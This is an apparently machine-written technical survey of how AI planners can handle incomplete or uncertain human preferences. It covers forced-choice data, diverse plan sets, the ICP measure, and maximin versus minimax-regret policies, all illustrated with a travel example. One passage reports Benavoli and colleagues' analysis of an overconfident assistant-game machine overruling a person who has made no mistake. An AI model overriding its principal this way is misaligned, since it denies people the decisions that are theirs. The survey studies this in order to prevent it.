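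Forced choice also hides indifference. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 people choose more than one item from menus of consumer goods. Most people's choices came close to maximising a utility function, and most of these people had at least one real tie in their preferences, typically more than three. Recording only one pick per menu would have made each tie look like a preference.

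Collecting more choices does not easily solve this problem. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Cajueiro and Ribeiro, 2025) shows that testing whether choices fit some incomplete preference is computationally hard and may require infinitely many observations. It can be easier to reject completeness for a whole population. *Identification of Incomplete Preferences* (Beresteanu and Rigotti, 2025) gives a method for doing this from aggregate data and applies it to the 2018 elections in Ohio. But a planner cannot learn from such a result which voter, or which traveller, could not compare the options.

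Benavoli and colleagues work out what forced choices look like to a machine that learns from them. They assume a person with two utility functions, for example one for time and one for cost. When she has to choose between incomparable options, she combines the two with a weight that varies a little from one choice to the next. As long as the weight varies only a little, the probability that she picks x over y is roughly

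Φ( (t · D₁ + (1 − t) · D₂) / (τ · |D₁ − D₂|) )

D₁ and D₂ are the advantages of x over y under the two utility functions, t is the average weight she puts on the first, and τ is the spread of that weight. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which is 50% at zero and approaches 100% for large positive values.

For p3 against p7, D₁ is 5 because p3 is 5 units faster, and D₂ is −10 because it costs 10 units more. With an average weight of 0.7 and a spread of 0.05, nearly all her weights fall between 0.6 and 0.8, and the formula gives a probability of about 75% that she picks p3. Between p3 and p4, she picks p3 practically every time because it is both faster and cheaper. A machine that assumes one utility function, with w = 0.7, would count a quarter of her choices between p3 and p7 as errors. Her choices have the same form as those of someone who makes random errors, except that the errors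 grow with the size of the trade-off.

Benavoli and colleagues then place this person in an assistance game, a two-player model in which human and machine share one reward function that only the human knows. The machine can carry out a new proposal, drop it, or let her decide. If she chooses without error, letting her decide is never worse than the alternatives. If she seems to make errors and the machine treats its estimate of her utility as exact, letting her decide is never the best move, because she can only agree with the machine or choose something it estimates to be worse. Forcing her to choose can therefore lead an overconfident machine to overrule someone who has made no mistake. A machine that accounts for the uncertainty in its estimate may still leave the decision to her.

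They propose letting people answer that they cannot compare the options, learning several utility functions instead of one, and treating an action as better only if it dominates. Letting an error-free person decide is then never a dominated choice. In a simulated example, they recovered two hidden utility functions from 100 choices in which the simulated person could keep more than one option. However, several functions are harder to estimate than one, so the machine stays uncertain for longer and defers more often.

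Benavoli and colleagues conclude that current alignment, which trains language models on forced comparisons of answers, is "flawed from the start". How much harm the forcing does depends on how often people cannot compare the options. Nielsen and Rigotti think it does little harm for simple gambles, but about half of their participants could not rank the gambles with complicated payoffs. Two long answers to a question differ in far more ways than two gambles do.

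### Hard choices for agents that optimise

Wang argues that the trouble goes beyond missing data, because AI agents that choose by optimising cannot represent a hard choice, his term for a choice between incomparable options. He calls this the Identification Problem. An agent that combines time and cost into one score always finds a better plan or an exact tie. An agent that lists the undominated options cannot identify a hard choice either. Five of the seven plans are undominated, and they stay on the list whether the traveller cannot compare them, finds two of them equally good, or has a settled weight of 0.7 and clearly prefers p3. Measuring how evenly an agent spreads its probability over options does not help, because ties and missing information also spread it evenly.

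Large language models are a harder case for this argument, since they can describe a choice as hard and explain why. Wang replies that such a model plays the role of a decision-maker and does not weigh objectives of its own. That may not matter for a planner if the system can predict that this traveller will be unable to rank two plans. Wang accepts that training could in principle produce such predictions but doubts that anyone can collect the data. If the traveller books Lisbon over Barcelona, he may have preferred it, picked it arbitrarily, or thought about it until he came to prefer it, and the booking looks the same in all three cases.

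He also objects to adding "incommensurable" to the list of answers, arguing that ordinary respondents cannot reliably tell it from indifference or uncertainty. The experiment with dictionary words is partly evidence against this, because untrained participants distinguished indifference from not knowing how to rank. But nobody has yet shown that they can distinguish incomparability from uncertainty about their own preferences.

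An agent that recognised a hard choice would still have to resolve it, which Wang calls the Resolution Problem. Resolving a hard choice, in his sense, means thinking one's way from no preference to a preference, as the student might do by deciding what kind of person to be. Tossing a coin doesn't count, because it selects an option without forming a preference. Wang knows of no technology that lets an agent revise its objectives as people do, since systems that modify their own rewards still follow procedures that humans designed. He is also unsure that anyone should want such technology, because the objectives of an agent free to change them could drift away from ours.

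Wang doubts that handing hard choices to a person is a good general rule. A self-driving car may face many such choices in a single journey, and passing them all to the driver would defeat the purpose of the car and could be dangerous. He expects similar problems in algorithmic trading. His doubts apply less where choices are few and there is time to make them. A traveller can take a minute to choose between p3 and p7, and if her priorities need to change, she is the right person to change them.

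Wang's own proposal is a way to identify hard choices. It uses Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz's theory that two options are incommensurable if it is permissible to prefer either one. An agent would contain several reward models with slightly different weights and would have a preference only when they all agree. For the traveller, five models might use the weights 0.6, 0.65, 0.7, 0.75 and 0.8. The first two favour p7 and the other three favour p3, so the agent marks the choice as hard. The split is the same with p3 at 14.5, but all five models favour p3 when it is at 12.

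Wang offers this as a concept and has not tested it. Mathematically, it resembles the sets of utility functions in Dubra and colleagues' theorem, and it shares their main practical difficulty, which is finding out which weights belong in the set. If forced choices are the only data, the range will be hard to tell from noise. The agent will also hardly ever find two different plans equally good, because plans that tie at one weight generally don't tie at the next.

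### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues draw a more radical conclusion in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, that these values may be incommensurable, and that preferences change over time and between contexts. A reward function can still work for a narrow task in which a person is willing to trade off her values. For a general assistant, they propose that the system instead meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected should negotiate.

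A travel planner built this way would not need the traveller's weighting of price against speed to behave well. The standards for a good travel agent might require it to mention the cheaper plan, state what the faster one costs, and book neither until she agrees.

Wang replies that the standards of a role can conflict too. A good travel agent should save the client money and also spare her a tiring journey, and these duties conflict over p3 and p7 just as her own wishes do. He adds that developers will keep using preference data because it is abundant, and that the alternatives are less democratic because they rely more on experts. His point about conflict is sound, but it applies mainly to standards about results. A rule that the agent must show the client both plans when it cannot rank them for her still gives clear guidance when time and cost conflict.

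### Telling ignorance from incomparability

A planner can look for incomparability by asking a few questions. The table shows the pattern of answers to expect from four travellers, assuming they answer honestly and notice small differences.

| Traveller | Asked repeatedly to pick p3 or p7 | Costs of p3 at which she hesitates | Answer if she need not pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a settled weight of 0.7 | p3, apart from slips | close to 16.7 | p3 |
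| Has a settled weight of 2/3 | either | 15 | equally good |
| Has a weight between 0.6 and 0.8 but does not know it | either at first, steadier as she learns | up to 12.5 to 25 at first, then fewer | don't know yet |
| Accepts every weight from 0.6 to 0.8 | either | 12.5 to 25 | cannot compare |

Repeating a question is easy but reveals little by itself, because people may change their answers by mistake or repeat them from memory to be consistent. The planner learns more by asking the question in a different form. For example, it can ask the person at what cost p3 would be exactly as good as p7. If she says 14, she should prefer p7 when p3 costs 15, and choosing p3 directly would contradict her answer. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) recounts an experiment of this kind from the 1980s, in which people gave the more prominent criterion more weight when they chose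 than when they matched values. When answers conflict in this way, the planner should not rely on a single weight, though the conflict may come from the wording of the questions.

A series of small improvements gives the planner more information, because it measures how wide the range of hesitation is. A traveller who cannot compare the options will hesitate over a wider range of costs than one who merely overlooks small differences. To distinguish ignorance from incomparability, the planner has to repeat the test later, for instance after the traveller has taken a slow trip and a fast one. If the range has shrunk, she has either discovered a preference or formed one, and the planner can use it either way. If it has not, further questions about the weight will probably waste her time.

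The simplest test is to let the traveller say she has no preference. The planner can offer "equally good" and "I can't say which is better" as separate answers. If she gives the second, it can ask whether some fact about the trips would help. In an experiment by Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), some people paid a small amount to postpone a choice, which the researchers took as a sign of true indecision. Cettolin and Riedl object that paying to postpone shows indecision only if incomplete preferences are linked to a wish to keep options open. A traveller might also pay to wait because she expects to hear tomorrow whether her meeting has moved.

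## Offering the person several plans

When it is unclear whether a traveller prefers p1 or p7, a planner can show her both. In 2009, Nguyen and colleagues proposed that a planner should return a small set of plans that is likely to contain one the person wants, and let her pick. She does not have to answer questions first, and the method can also help someone who forms a preference only after seeing the options.

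A larger set of plans is more likely to contain the right one, but finding even one plan can take a long time, and few people will read through fifty. The planner therefore has to select a handful from a very large number of possible plans. Nguyen and colleagues give one method for a planner that has no information about the person's preferences, and another for a planner that is given the attributes that matter to her but not how much each one matters.

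### When the planner knows nothing

A planner with no information about the traveller cannot estimate how much she would like a plan. It can still compare plans with each other and select some that differ widely. The simplest measure of difference is the action distance:

δ(p, q) = 1 − (number of actions in both plans) / (number of actions in at least one plan)

Suppose one trip uses a tram, a train and a taxi, and another uses the same tram and train but ends with a bus. The trips share two of the four different actions they use between them, so their distance is 0.5. Plans with the same actions have distance 0, and plans with no action in common have distance 1.

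The same formula works for causal links. A causal link connects two actions when the first brings about a fact that the second needs, as when buying a ticket makes it possible to board a train. A third measure, the state distance, compares the facts that hold after each step of the two plans and averages the differences. Two plans can share no actions and still pass through similar states. In one example from Nguyen and colleagues, the action distance is 1 and the state distance is 0.72. The state distance falls to 0.5 if the planner treats the shorter plan as waiting at its goal until the longer one ends.

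The task is then to find k plans, any two of which are at least d apart. *Polyscene* (2026), which uses planning to write scenarios, states a more general version in which the planner returns at most k plans, each within a cost limit, and either maximizes their diversity or keeps it at least d. Without the cost limit, a planner could make two trips look different by adding a pointless detour to one.

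Nguyen and colleagues assume that plans with different actions are less likely to be equally good for the person. A diverse set should then cover more levels of her ranking and so be more likely to include a top plan. They illustrate this with five plans, two at the top of her ranking, two on the level below and one at the bottom. The chance that two plans include a top plan is 1/2 if they come from the same level and 3/4 if they come from different levels. However, the chance is already 7/10 for two plans picked at random from all five, so diversity adds little in this example even if the assumption holds.

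### Plans that only look different

The assumption can fail in both directions. *Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues, 2023) compares distance measures on Depots, a standard test problem in which hoists and trucks move crates. Two of its plans have 15 actions each and do the same work, but one uses the first truck throughout and the other uses the second. Nine actions in each plan name the truck, so the plans share only 6 of their 24 distinct actions. Their action distance is therefore 0.75, while their state distance is only 0.21. Unless the trucks differ in some way that matters, a person who saw both plans would in effect see the same plan twice.

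Another pair of plans has the same 15 actions in a different order. One crate reaches its place after ten steps in the first plan and at the end in the second. The action distance between the plans is 0, although someone waiting for the crate may care a great deal about which one is used.

Abdelwahed and colleagues propose a measure that compares when and in what order two plans achieve their goals. It distinguishes the other pair of plans but treats the two truck plans as identical, even for someone who pays more to use the second truck. A few hand-picked pairs are not enough to establish how often the assumption fails, but they suggest that no fixed measure of distance will suit everyone, since a difference that matters to one person may not matter to another.

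In a newer framework, behaviour planning, somebody therefore starts by supplying a set of features, and the planner looks for plans that differ in them. *Diverse Planning with Simulators via Linear Temporal Logic* (2025) describes this framework and extends it to problems that have a simulator but no symbolic model. An earlier method for such problems sometimes returned plans that did the same task with different actions. For a trip, the features might be the means of transport and the number of changes. But someone has to know that the traveller cares about these, so the planning now depends on some information about her.

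### Searching for plans that are far apart

Nguyen and colleagues adapted two existing planners to produce diverse sets of plans. The first, GP-CSP, turns a planning problem into a set of variables and constraints. Each variable stands for a fact at a certain step, and its value is the action that makes the fact true. Any assignment of values that satisfies all the constraints is a plan. To obtain several plans, Nguyen and colleagues added a constraint that each new plan must be at least a distance d from every earlier one. This method solved more problems than searching for all the plans at once.

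They tested this on six logistics problems against a solver that made its choices at random. On the slowest problem, the random solver took about 6,100 seconds on average to find a plan, while the solver with an action-distance constraint took 179 seconds. The sets of plans found with constraints were also more diverse. On average, they were 2.8 times as diverse when measured by causal links, 4.3 times by actions and 7.3 times by states.

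Action distance was the hardest to enforce. GP-CSP solved 237 combinations of d and k with it, compared with 462 for states and 565 for causal links. On the slowest problem, the largest action distance at which it found even two plans was 0.2. Two plans at that distance share 80% of their actions, so a person might well see little difference between them.

The second planner, LPG, handles larger problems. It starts from a flawed plan and repairs the flaws one by one, adding or removing actions and estimating how good each possible repair is. The modified version, LPG-d, rates a repair lower if it brings the plan closer to one it has already found. LPG-d can also require each plan in a pair to have enough actions that the other lacks. Without this requirement, the planner may reach the required distance by making one plan much longer than the other.

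Nguyen later tested LPG-d on 266 combinations of d and k, with distances (d) from 0.05 to 0.95, 2 to 32 plans (k) and a limit of five minutes. It solved 161 combinations on a large problem with drivers and lorries, 242 on one with satellites, 252 on a storage problem and 210 on one with floor tiles. On a logistics problem it solved 176, while the original LPG, run repeatedly until it happened to find enough different plans, solved 107. Planners can therefore produce diverse sets in a reasonable time. But nobody chose from these sets, so the experiments do not show whether diverse sets make people more likely to find a plan they want.

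### When only the weights are missing

In the seven-plan example, the planner knows that the traveller cares about time and cost, and lacks only the weight w. It can then judge a set of plans by what she can expect to get from it. Nguyen and colleagues use a measure from operations research, the Integrated Convex Preference (ICP), which is the expected burden when the person picks the best plan in the set P for her weight:

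ICP(P) = ∫ h(w) · min [w × time(p) + (1 − w) × cost(p)] dw

The minimum is over the plans p in P, the integral runs from 0 to 1, and h(w) is the planner's probability distribution over the weights. Lower values are better.

The burden is 5 + 7w for p7, 15 − 8w for p3 and 25 − 21w for p1. If w is uniformly distributed and the planner shows only p7, the ICP is the average of 5 + 7w, which is 8.5. If the planner shows p1 and p7, the traveller picks p7 when w is below 5/7 and p1 when it is above, because the two burdens are equal at 5/7. If it also shows p3, she picks p7 when w is below 2/3, p3 when w is between 2/3 and 10/13, and p1 when w is above 10/13. Integrating the burden of the plan she picks over each range gives the remaining values.

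| Plans shown | Part from p7 | Part from p3 | Part from p1 | ICP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p7 | 8.50 | – | – | 8.50 |
| p3, p7 | 4.89 | 2.78 | – | 7.67 |
| p1, p7 | 5.36 | – | 2.00 | 7.36 |
| p1, p3, p7 | 4.89 | 0.95 | 1.48 | 7.32 |

Offering p1 as well as p7 lowers the expected burden by 1.14, but adding p3 lowers it by only another 0.04. The other four plans are never the best, so adding them would not lower it at all. Even for the traveller who would benefit most from p3, whose weight is 5/7, adding it lowers the burden only from 10.0 to 9.3.

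Adding a plan never makes the ICP worse, so a planner using only that measure has no reason to keep the set small. Somebody has to limit the number of plans or count the attention each one takes as a burden on the traveller. If reading about p3 adds more than 0.04 units of burden, the planner should leave it out.

The best set also depends on what she has told the planner. Suppose her two rough statements have narrowed w to between 0.5 and 0.77. If all weights in this range are equally likely, the ICP is 9.15 for the set {p3, p7} and 9.29 for {p1, p7}, so the planner should now show p3 instead of p1.

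These results depend on the burden formula. If the planner shows only p1 and p7, the traveller who wants p5 because of her firm budget has to take p7, which is 2 units slower. A traveller with an incomplete preference might reasonably choose p3, but the planner would drop it to save her a little reading. Showing all five undominated plans would serve both travellers better, if five are not too many.

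### Searching for a good set

In most problems, the planner has no table of plans and has to search for each one. The simplest method is to draw several weights from h(w), find the best plan for each, and remove duplicates. But many weights may lead to the same plan. In the example, only about 10% of weights give p3, so a sample of ten misses p3 about a third of the time.

Sampling also ignores the plans already in the set. Suppose the set contains p2 and p5 and the next weight is 0.8. Sampling adds p1 because its burden at that weight is 8.2, compared with 10.6 for p7. The ICP is then 10.05. Adding p7 instead would have given an ICP of about 7.7, because neither p2 nor p5 is cheap.

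The planner can instead, at each step, look for the plan that most lowers the ICP of the set, but the result then depends heavily on the first plans it finds. Nguyen and colleagues therefore combined the two methods. Their hybrid finds its first plans for three sampled weights and then adds plans that lower the ICP.

They tested sampling and the hybrid on 20 problems in each of three transport domains, with at most ten plans per set and ten minutes per problem. With uniform weights, sampling found a set with a lower ICP than LPG-d's on 56 of the 60 problems, and the hybrid did so on 57. LPG-d was at a disadvantage because it ignored the distribution of weights, which is used to calculate ICP. The comparison shows that the search can use partial knowledge, but again no people chose from the sets.

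The hybrid beat sampling on 37 of the 60 problems, tied on 6 and lost on 17. It lost mainly on large problems, where finding the first three plans took up most of the ten minutes. Its advantage also shrank in some cases when the weight was known more precisely. With weights concentrated around 0.2, sampling won on 10 of the 20 driver-and-lorry problems and the hybrid on 8.

Nguyen points out two further limits. The formula assumes that the trade-off between two attributes doesn't depend on anything else, but a passenger may pay more for a non-stop flight if she has to fly at night. And the time to compute the general form of the measure grows roughly exponentially with the number of attributes, so a method that works for time and cost may be too slow for ten attributes.

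### What the person has to do

Offering a set of plans leaves the person to read them, understand how they differ and judge which is best for her. ICP assumes that she always judges correctly. She probably will if each plan has only two numbers to compare, but a real itinerary has connections, conditions and risks that are easy to overlook.

People may also like plans that do not help them. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) studies step-by-step plans for answering questions and compares the plans that help people with those that help language-model agents. Its subtitle states the conclusion: "Aligning Models with Preferences is Misaligned with What Helps Users". Taking a trip differs from answering a question because much of what matters is how the traveller feels about it. Still, the result is a reason for any planner that shows several plans not to treat the person's pick as proof that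 the plan is good for her.

A planner can make it easier for a person to judge the plans by letting her ask about them. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), language-model agents translate a person's questions into formal queries about the possible plans and put the answers into ordinary language. She can ask why a plan leaves out a goal, how to achieve it, or whether she can insist on more goals. A traveller who sees p1 and p7 could ask whether there is anything in between, and would find p3 even if the planner had left it out to keep the set small.

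The method works best for a choice that the person makes once. Other systems show a few examples, let the person criticise them, and repeat until she is satisfied. Nguyen argues that this approach suits problems where the options already exist or take little computation to produce, while in many planning problems each new round would require another long search. His argument is weaker for flights or hotels, where a system can fetch new options after every remark.

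If the traveller books a trip every week, reading several plans each time becomes tiresome. The planner should also learn from her earlier choices. If she picks p1 over p7, and the burden formula is right, her weight is at least 5/7, so the planner can narrow h(w) before the next trip. Nguyen and colleagues suggested this kind of learning in their 2011 paper but left it to future work.

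## Choosing one plan without asking

A planner cannot always show the traveller several plans and wait for her to pick. If the railway cancels her connection while she is asleep on a night train, the planner may have to rebook her before the last seats sell out. Her weight could be anywhere in the feasible set, so the planner needs a rule for choosing one plan.

The table lists four such rules. V(π, r) is the value of policy π if r is her true reward function, and V*(r) is the value of the best policy for r.

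| Rule | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value | max over π of E[V(π, r)] | best on average |
| Maximin | max over π of min over r of V(π, r) | best in its worst case |
| Minimax regret | min over π of max over r of [V*(r) − V(π, r)] | smallest possible loss against the best policy |
| Percentile | max over π and y of y, where P(V(π, r) ≥ y) ≥ 1 − ε | highest value that the planner can promise with confidence 1 − ε |

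The expected-value and percentile rules need a prior, a probability distribution over reward functions, while maximin and minimax regret need only the feasible set. Regan and Boutilier trace minimax regret to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it.

Delage and Mannor's *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration* presents the percentile criterion as a trade-off between optimism and pessimism. With ε = 5%, the planner scores each policy by the value it has a 95% chance of reaching, and looks for the policy with the highest score. As ε falls to zero, the criterion approaches maximin over the reward functions that the prior allows. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) recommends such guarantees because they make a policy less likely to disappoint the people who rely on it. But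 the criterion is NP-hard to optimise in general, although some forms of uncertainty are easier. It also puts no limit on how bad the remaining 5% of cases can be.

### Three rules and seven plans

In the running example, a plan's value is the negative of its burden, so maximin picks the plan whose largest burden is smallest. In the table, w can be anything from 0 to 1, and the expected burden is based on a uniform prior over w.

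| Plan | Expected burden | Largest burden | Regret at w = 0 | Regret at w = 1 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 14.5 | 25 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| p2 | 14 | 22 | 17 | 2 | 17 |
| p3 | 11 | 15 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| p4 | 14 | 20 | 15 | 4 | 15 |
| p5 | 11 | 12 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| p6 | 12.5 | 14 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| p7 | 8.5 | 12 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The expected-value rule picks p7, which has an expected burden of 8.5. Because each burden is linear in w, the rule only needs the average weight and picks the plan with the lowest burden at that weight. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) proves the same for MDPs with known transition probabilities, where the planner can average the possible reward functions and solve one ordinary MDP.

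p5 and p7 tie under maximin because both have a largest burden of 12. For p5, the worst case is a traveller who cares only about cost, and p7 would have given her a burden of 5. For p7, it is a traveller who cares only about time, and p1 would have given her a burden of 4. Maximin does not take these alternatives into account. Regret counts only the part of the burden that another plan would have avoided, which is 7 for p5 and 8 for p7, so minimax regret picks p5. This plan is a compromise that is not the best for any value of w but is never very far from the best.

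To find a plan's largest regret, it is enough to check w = 0 and w = 1. A plan's burden is a straight line in w. The smallest burden available at each w is the lowest of seven such lines, so its graph can bend only downwards. Regret is the plan's burden minus this smallest burden, so its graph can bend only upwards and must be highest at one end of the range.

A little information can make the choice of rule unimportant. Earlier, the traveller's two rough statements narrowed w to between 0.5 and 10/13. Over that range, all three rules pick p7, and its largest regret is only 1.54.

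### Letting chance decide

The planner can lower its maximum expected regret if it may randomise. Suppose it books p7 with probability q and p3 otherwise. The expected regret is 10(1 − q) at w = 0 and 8q + 3(1 − q) at w = 1. These are equal, at about 5.33, when q = 7/15, and no other mixture of the seven plans has a smaller maximum. Randomising also helps under maximin, where booking p7 with probability 8/15 and p3 with probability 7/15 cuts the largest expected burden from 12 to 9.67.

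Once lotteries are allowed, there is less reason to choose p5. A lottery that gives p7 with probability 0.4 and p3 with probability 0.6 takes 9 and costs 11 on average, while p5 takes 10 and costs 12. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) finds a similar role for chance in choosing treatments from imperfect data. The minimax-regret rule gives or withholds a treatment when the data show whether it helps or harms, and otherwise randomises to balance the two possible mistakes.

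The 5.33 is an average taken before the draw. After the draw, the traveller may lose up to 10 if she has p3, or up to 8 if she has p7. The average means more if she repeats the trip, because the planner can book p7 on seven trips out of fifteen and p3 on the other eight, which keeps her average loss per trip to at most 5.33 whatever her weight. For a single trip, she may reasonably ask why the planner chose her train at random. Grand-Clément raises the same concern about medical treatment, where doctors would have to explain such a choice.

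### When one weight affects many steps

Real trips involve a series of decisions, and more than one number is usually unknown. Regan and Boutilier's 2009 paper on reward elicitation treats this case with the feasible sets described earlier. Their later work uses the term "imprecise-reward MDP" for an MDP like this, where the states, actions and transition probabilities are known but the rewards are only partly known.

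To write down regret in this setting, they describe a policy by its visitation frequencies, where f(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. The value of the policy is then

r · f = Σ r(s, a) · f(s, a)

Not every list of numbers f belongs to a policy. The visits to each state s′ have to equal the probability α(s′) of starting there plus the discounted visits that arrive from elsewhere:

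Σ f(s′, a) = α(s′) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · f(s, a)

The sum on the left runs over actions and the sum on the right over states and actions. Any f that satisfies these equations and has no negative entries belongs to a policy, which takes action a in state s with probability f(s, a) divided by the total visits to s. With g standing for the frequencies of a competing policy, minimax regret is

min over f of max over r of max over g of (r · g − r · f)

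Planners usually solve MDPs by dynamic programming, which works backwards one step at a time. Applied to regret, this method would look for the worst reward function separately at each step, although the traveller has the same preferences throughout. Suppose she travels out and back, can take any of the seven plans each way, and has one weight for both journeys. A step-by-step method picks p5 twice, with a largest regret of 7 + 7 = 14. Taking p7 out and p3 back has a regret of 10 at w = 0 and 11 at w = 1, and its regret never exceeds 11. The step-by-step method rejects this pair because it adds the regret of 8 for p7 at w = 1 to the regret of 10 for p3 at w = 0, giving 18, even though one traveller cannot have both weights.

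Maximin has the same difficulty when an unknown weight affects several steps, but it is easier to solve. Grand-Clément shows that if linear constraints define the feasible set, the planner can find the maximin policy with a linear program over the visitation frequencies.

### Finding the policy with the smallest largest regret

Minimax regret is harder because the planner has to compare its policy with the best policy for every feasible reward function, and there are infinitely many of these. Regan and Boutilier restate the problem as finding the smallest number δ, and a policy f, such that r · g − r · f ≤ δ for every feasible r and every policy g. Only a few of these constraints affect the answer, so they generate them as needed:

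1. **Master problem.** The planner keeps a short list of pairs, each with a reward function r and a best policy g for it. It finds the policy f whose largest regret over this list is smallest. This is a linear program.
2. **Adversary's subproblem.** An imaginary adversary now searches the whole feasible set for the reward function, with its best policy, that gives f the largest regret.
3. **Stopping test.** If this regret equals the master problem's δ, no reward function outside the list makes f look worse, and f is optimal. Otherwise the planner adds the new pair to the list and solves the master problem again.

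The seven-plan example takes three rounds if the planner may randomise. The list starts empty, so any plan, say p7, solves the master problem with δ = 0. The adversary returns w = 1 and p1, against which p7 loses 8. With that pair on the list, the solution is p1, again with δ = 0, and the adversary returns w = 0 and p7, against which p1 loses 20. With both pairs on the list, the solution is the mixture of p7 and p3 with δ = 5.33. The adversary cannot find a larger loss, so the procedure stops.

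In every round, δ is a lower bound on the minimax regret, because the list restricts the adversary. The adversary's answer is an upper bound, because the policy just found never loses more than that. The planner can therefore stop early and know how far from optimal its policy might be. On 20 random MDPs with ten states and five actions, Regan and Boutilier found that the gap between the bounds shrank very quickly at first.

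Nearly all the computing time goes into the subproblem, in which the adversary chooses r and g together and the objective multiplies them. Regan and Boutilier turn this into a mixed-integer program with a yes-or-no variable for each state and action, and they could solve it exactly only for small MDPs. A faster version lets the variables take fractional values. Its error in minimax regret was well under 10% on average, and its error in the subproblem did not grow with the number of states. On the problem with two servers and 900 state-action pairs, each computation took less than three seconds. But the faster version can underestimate the adversary's best answer, so the planner no longer has a firm upper bound on the loss.

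### Policies that could be the best

The adversary needs to consider only policies that are optimal for at least one feasible reward function. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) calls these policies nondominated, though "potentially optimal" is clearer. The term is narrower than "undominated" as applied to the seven plans, because p2 and p5 are undominated but only p1, p3 and p7 are potentially optimal.

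With a list of these policies, the planner can replace the mixed-integer program with one small linear program per policy. On random MDPs with three to seven states, this took roughly a tenth of the time. Making the list is harder. Regan and Boutilier's algorithm, πWitness, starts from one potentially optimal policy and changes its action in a single state. It then looks for a reward function under which the changed policy beats every policy on the list. If one exists, the algorithm adds the best policy for that reward function. It stops when no such change helps.

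The length of the list depends mainly on how many numbers in the reward function are unknown. When rewards depended on two features, increasing the number of states from 4 to 64 raised the average number of policies only from about 3 to 11. The table shows averages for MDPs with 64 states as the number of unknowns grows.

| Unknown reward parameters | Potentially optimal policies | Time to find them |
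|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

Computers are faster now, but the growth is still a problem when a traveller is described by ten or twenty unknown weights. Xu and Mannor proved in 2009 that computing minimax regret for these MDPs is NP-hard.

A partial list often works nearly as well. If the best policy on the partial list is never more than some amount worse than the best policy overall, the planner's largest regret is at most twice that amount above the minimum. On problems with 256 states and six unknowns, the first 500 policies brought the relative error in minimax regret below 2%. Finding them took under two hours, but the planner can do this before working with a user. Each regret computation then took less than half a second.

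πWitness does not report how large the error of its partial list is. Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, give an algorithm that does. It divides the feasible set into regions according to which policy on the list is best, and checks the corners of the regions, where the error must be largest. If the list for the seven-plan example contains p1 and p7, the corner between their regions is w = 5/7, where p3 is better than both, so the algorithm adds p3. The planner can also revise the list while it talks to the user, dropping policies that her answers have ruled out and adding others. The test problem was a system that prompts people with dementia through tasks such as washing their hands, with twelve unknown reward parameters and simulated answers. With a fixed list, the guaranteed bound on regret stalled at about 18% of its starting value. With a revised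 list, it fell to zero.

*A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) uses the same regions to find the policies faster. Its algorithm works out the borders of one region and steps across each border into the next. For the traveller, it could start at w = 0 with p7, cross 2/3 to reach p3, and cross 10/13 to reach p1. Its running time is proportional to the number of policies, and in tests it was orders of magnitude faster than πWitness. On problems with 64 states and about 10,700 potentially optimal policies, an approximate version took 26 seconds to bring the error below 5%, while πWitness took 243 seconds.

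### When information arrives later

Sometimes the planner has to prepare a small set of policies before it knows the person's preferences, but will learn them in time to choose one. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, study this case for a finite list of possible MDPs, which may differ in their rewards, transition probabilities or both. A rescue team, for example, can rehearse only a few strategies before it sees which roads are blocked. Their algorithm searches over ways to group the possible MDPs and finds one policy for each group. The problem is NP-hard even with a single policy, if that policy may not randomise or remember the past.

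Across their benchmarks, adding a second prepared policy reduced regret the most, often to near zero. The same pattern holds for the seven plans. If the planner can hold only one reservation, the best choice is p5, with a largest regret of 7. If it can hold both p1 and p7 and let the traveller pick at the station, the largest regret is 0.71. Where a second reservation is cheap, adding it matters far more than which decision rule the planner uses.

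The planner may also learn while it carries out a policy. In Grand-Clément's example, one action is worth 1 each time and the other is worth nothing. Suppose the actions are two breakfasts that a planner can order for a guest each morning, with a discount factor of 0.9. If the planner never learns what she thinks, it can guarantee an expected value of 5 by tossing a coin each day. If it sees her reaction to the first breakfast, it can order the right one from then on and reach 9.5.

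But suppose she might also like both breakfasts equally, at ½ each, or have any preference in between. The planner can then again guarantee only 5, because learning is useless if the breakfasts are equally good. Maximin therefore gives the same score to the policy that learns and the policy that ignores her. Minimax regret favours learning, because ignoring her can lose 5 compared with always ordering her favourite, while learning from the first morning loses at most 0.5. This is a strong reason to prefer minimax regret to maximin for a planner that serves the same person repeatedly.

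### The dispute over minimax regret

Bayesians, who hold that a planner should choose by expected value under a prior, object that minimax regret ignores how likely each weight is. Plan p7 has a smaller burden than p5 for every w below 7/9, but minimax regret still selects p5 as long as w = 1 remains possible, even if the planner has good evidence that most travellers like this one care mainly about cost. Choosing the plan with the smallest expected burden also minimizes expected regret under any prior, because the best achievable burden at each weight does not depend on the planner's choice.

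Regan and Boutilier reply that minimax regret needs no prior and guarantees that, whatever the true reward function, no other policy can beat the chosen one by more than the computed amount. This guarantee is valuable when a prior would be little more than a guess, as a uniform prior often is. They add that minimax-regret decisions are often easier to compute than expected-value ones. The opposite seems true for a single choice under uncertain rewards, since averaging the rewards leaves one ordinary MDP to solve, while minimax regret is NP-hard.

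In the seven-plan example, choosing p5 instead of p7 reduces the largest regret from 8 to 7 but raises the expected burden under a uniform prior from 8.5 to 11. A planner can compute both figures before it decides. Here, p7 looks like the better choice unless there is reason to think the traveller cares almost only about time.

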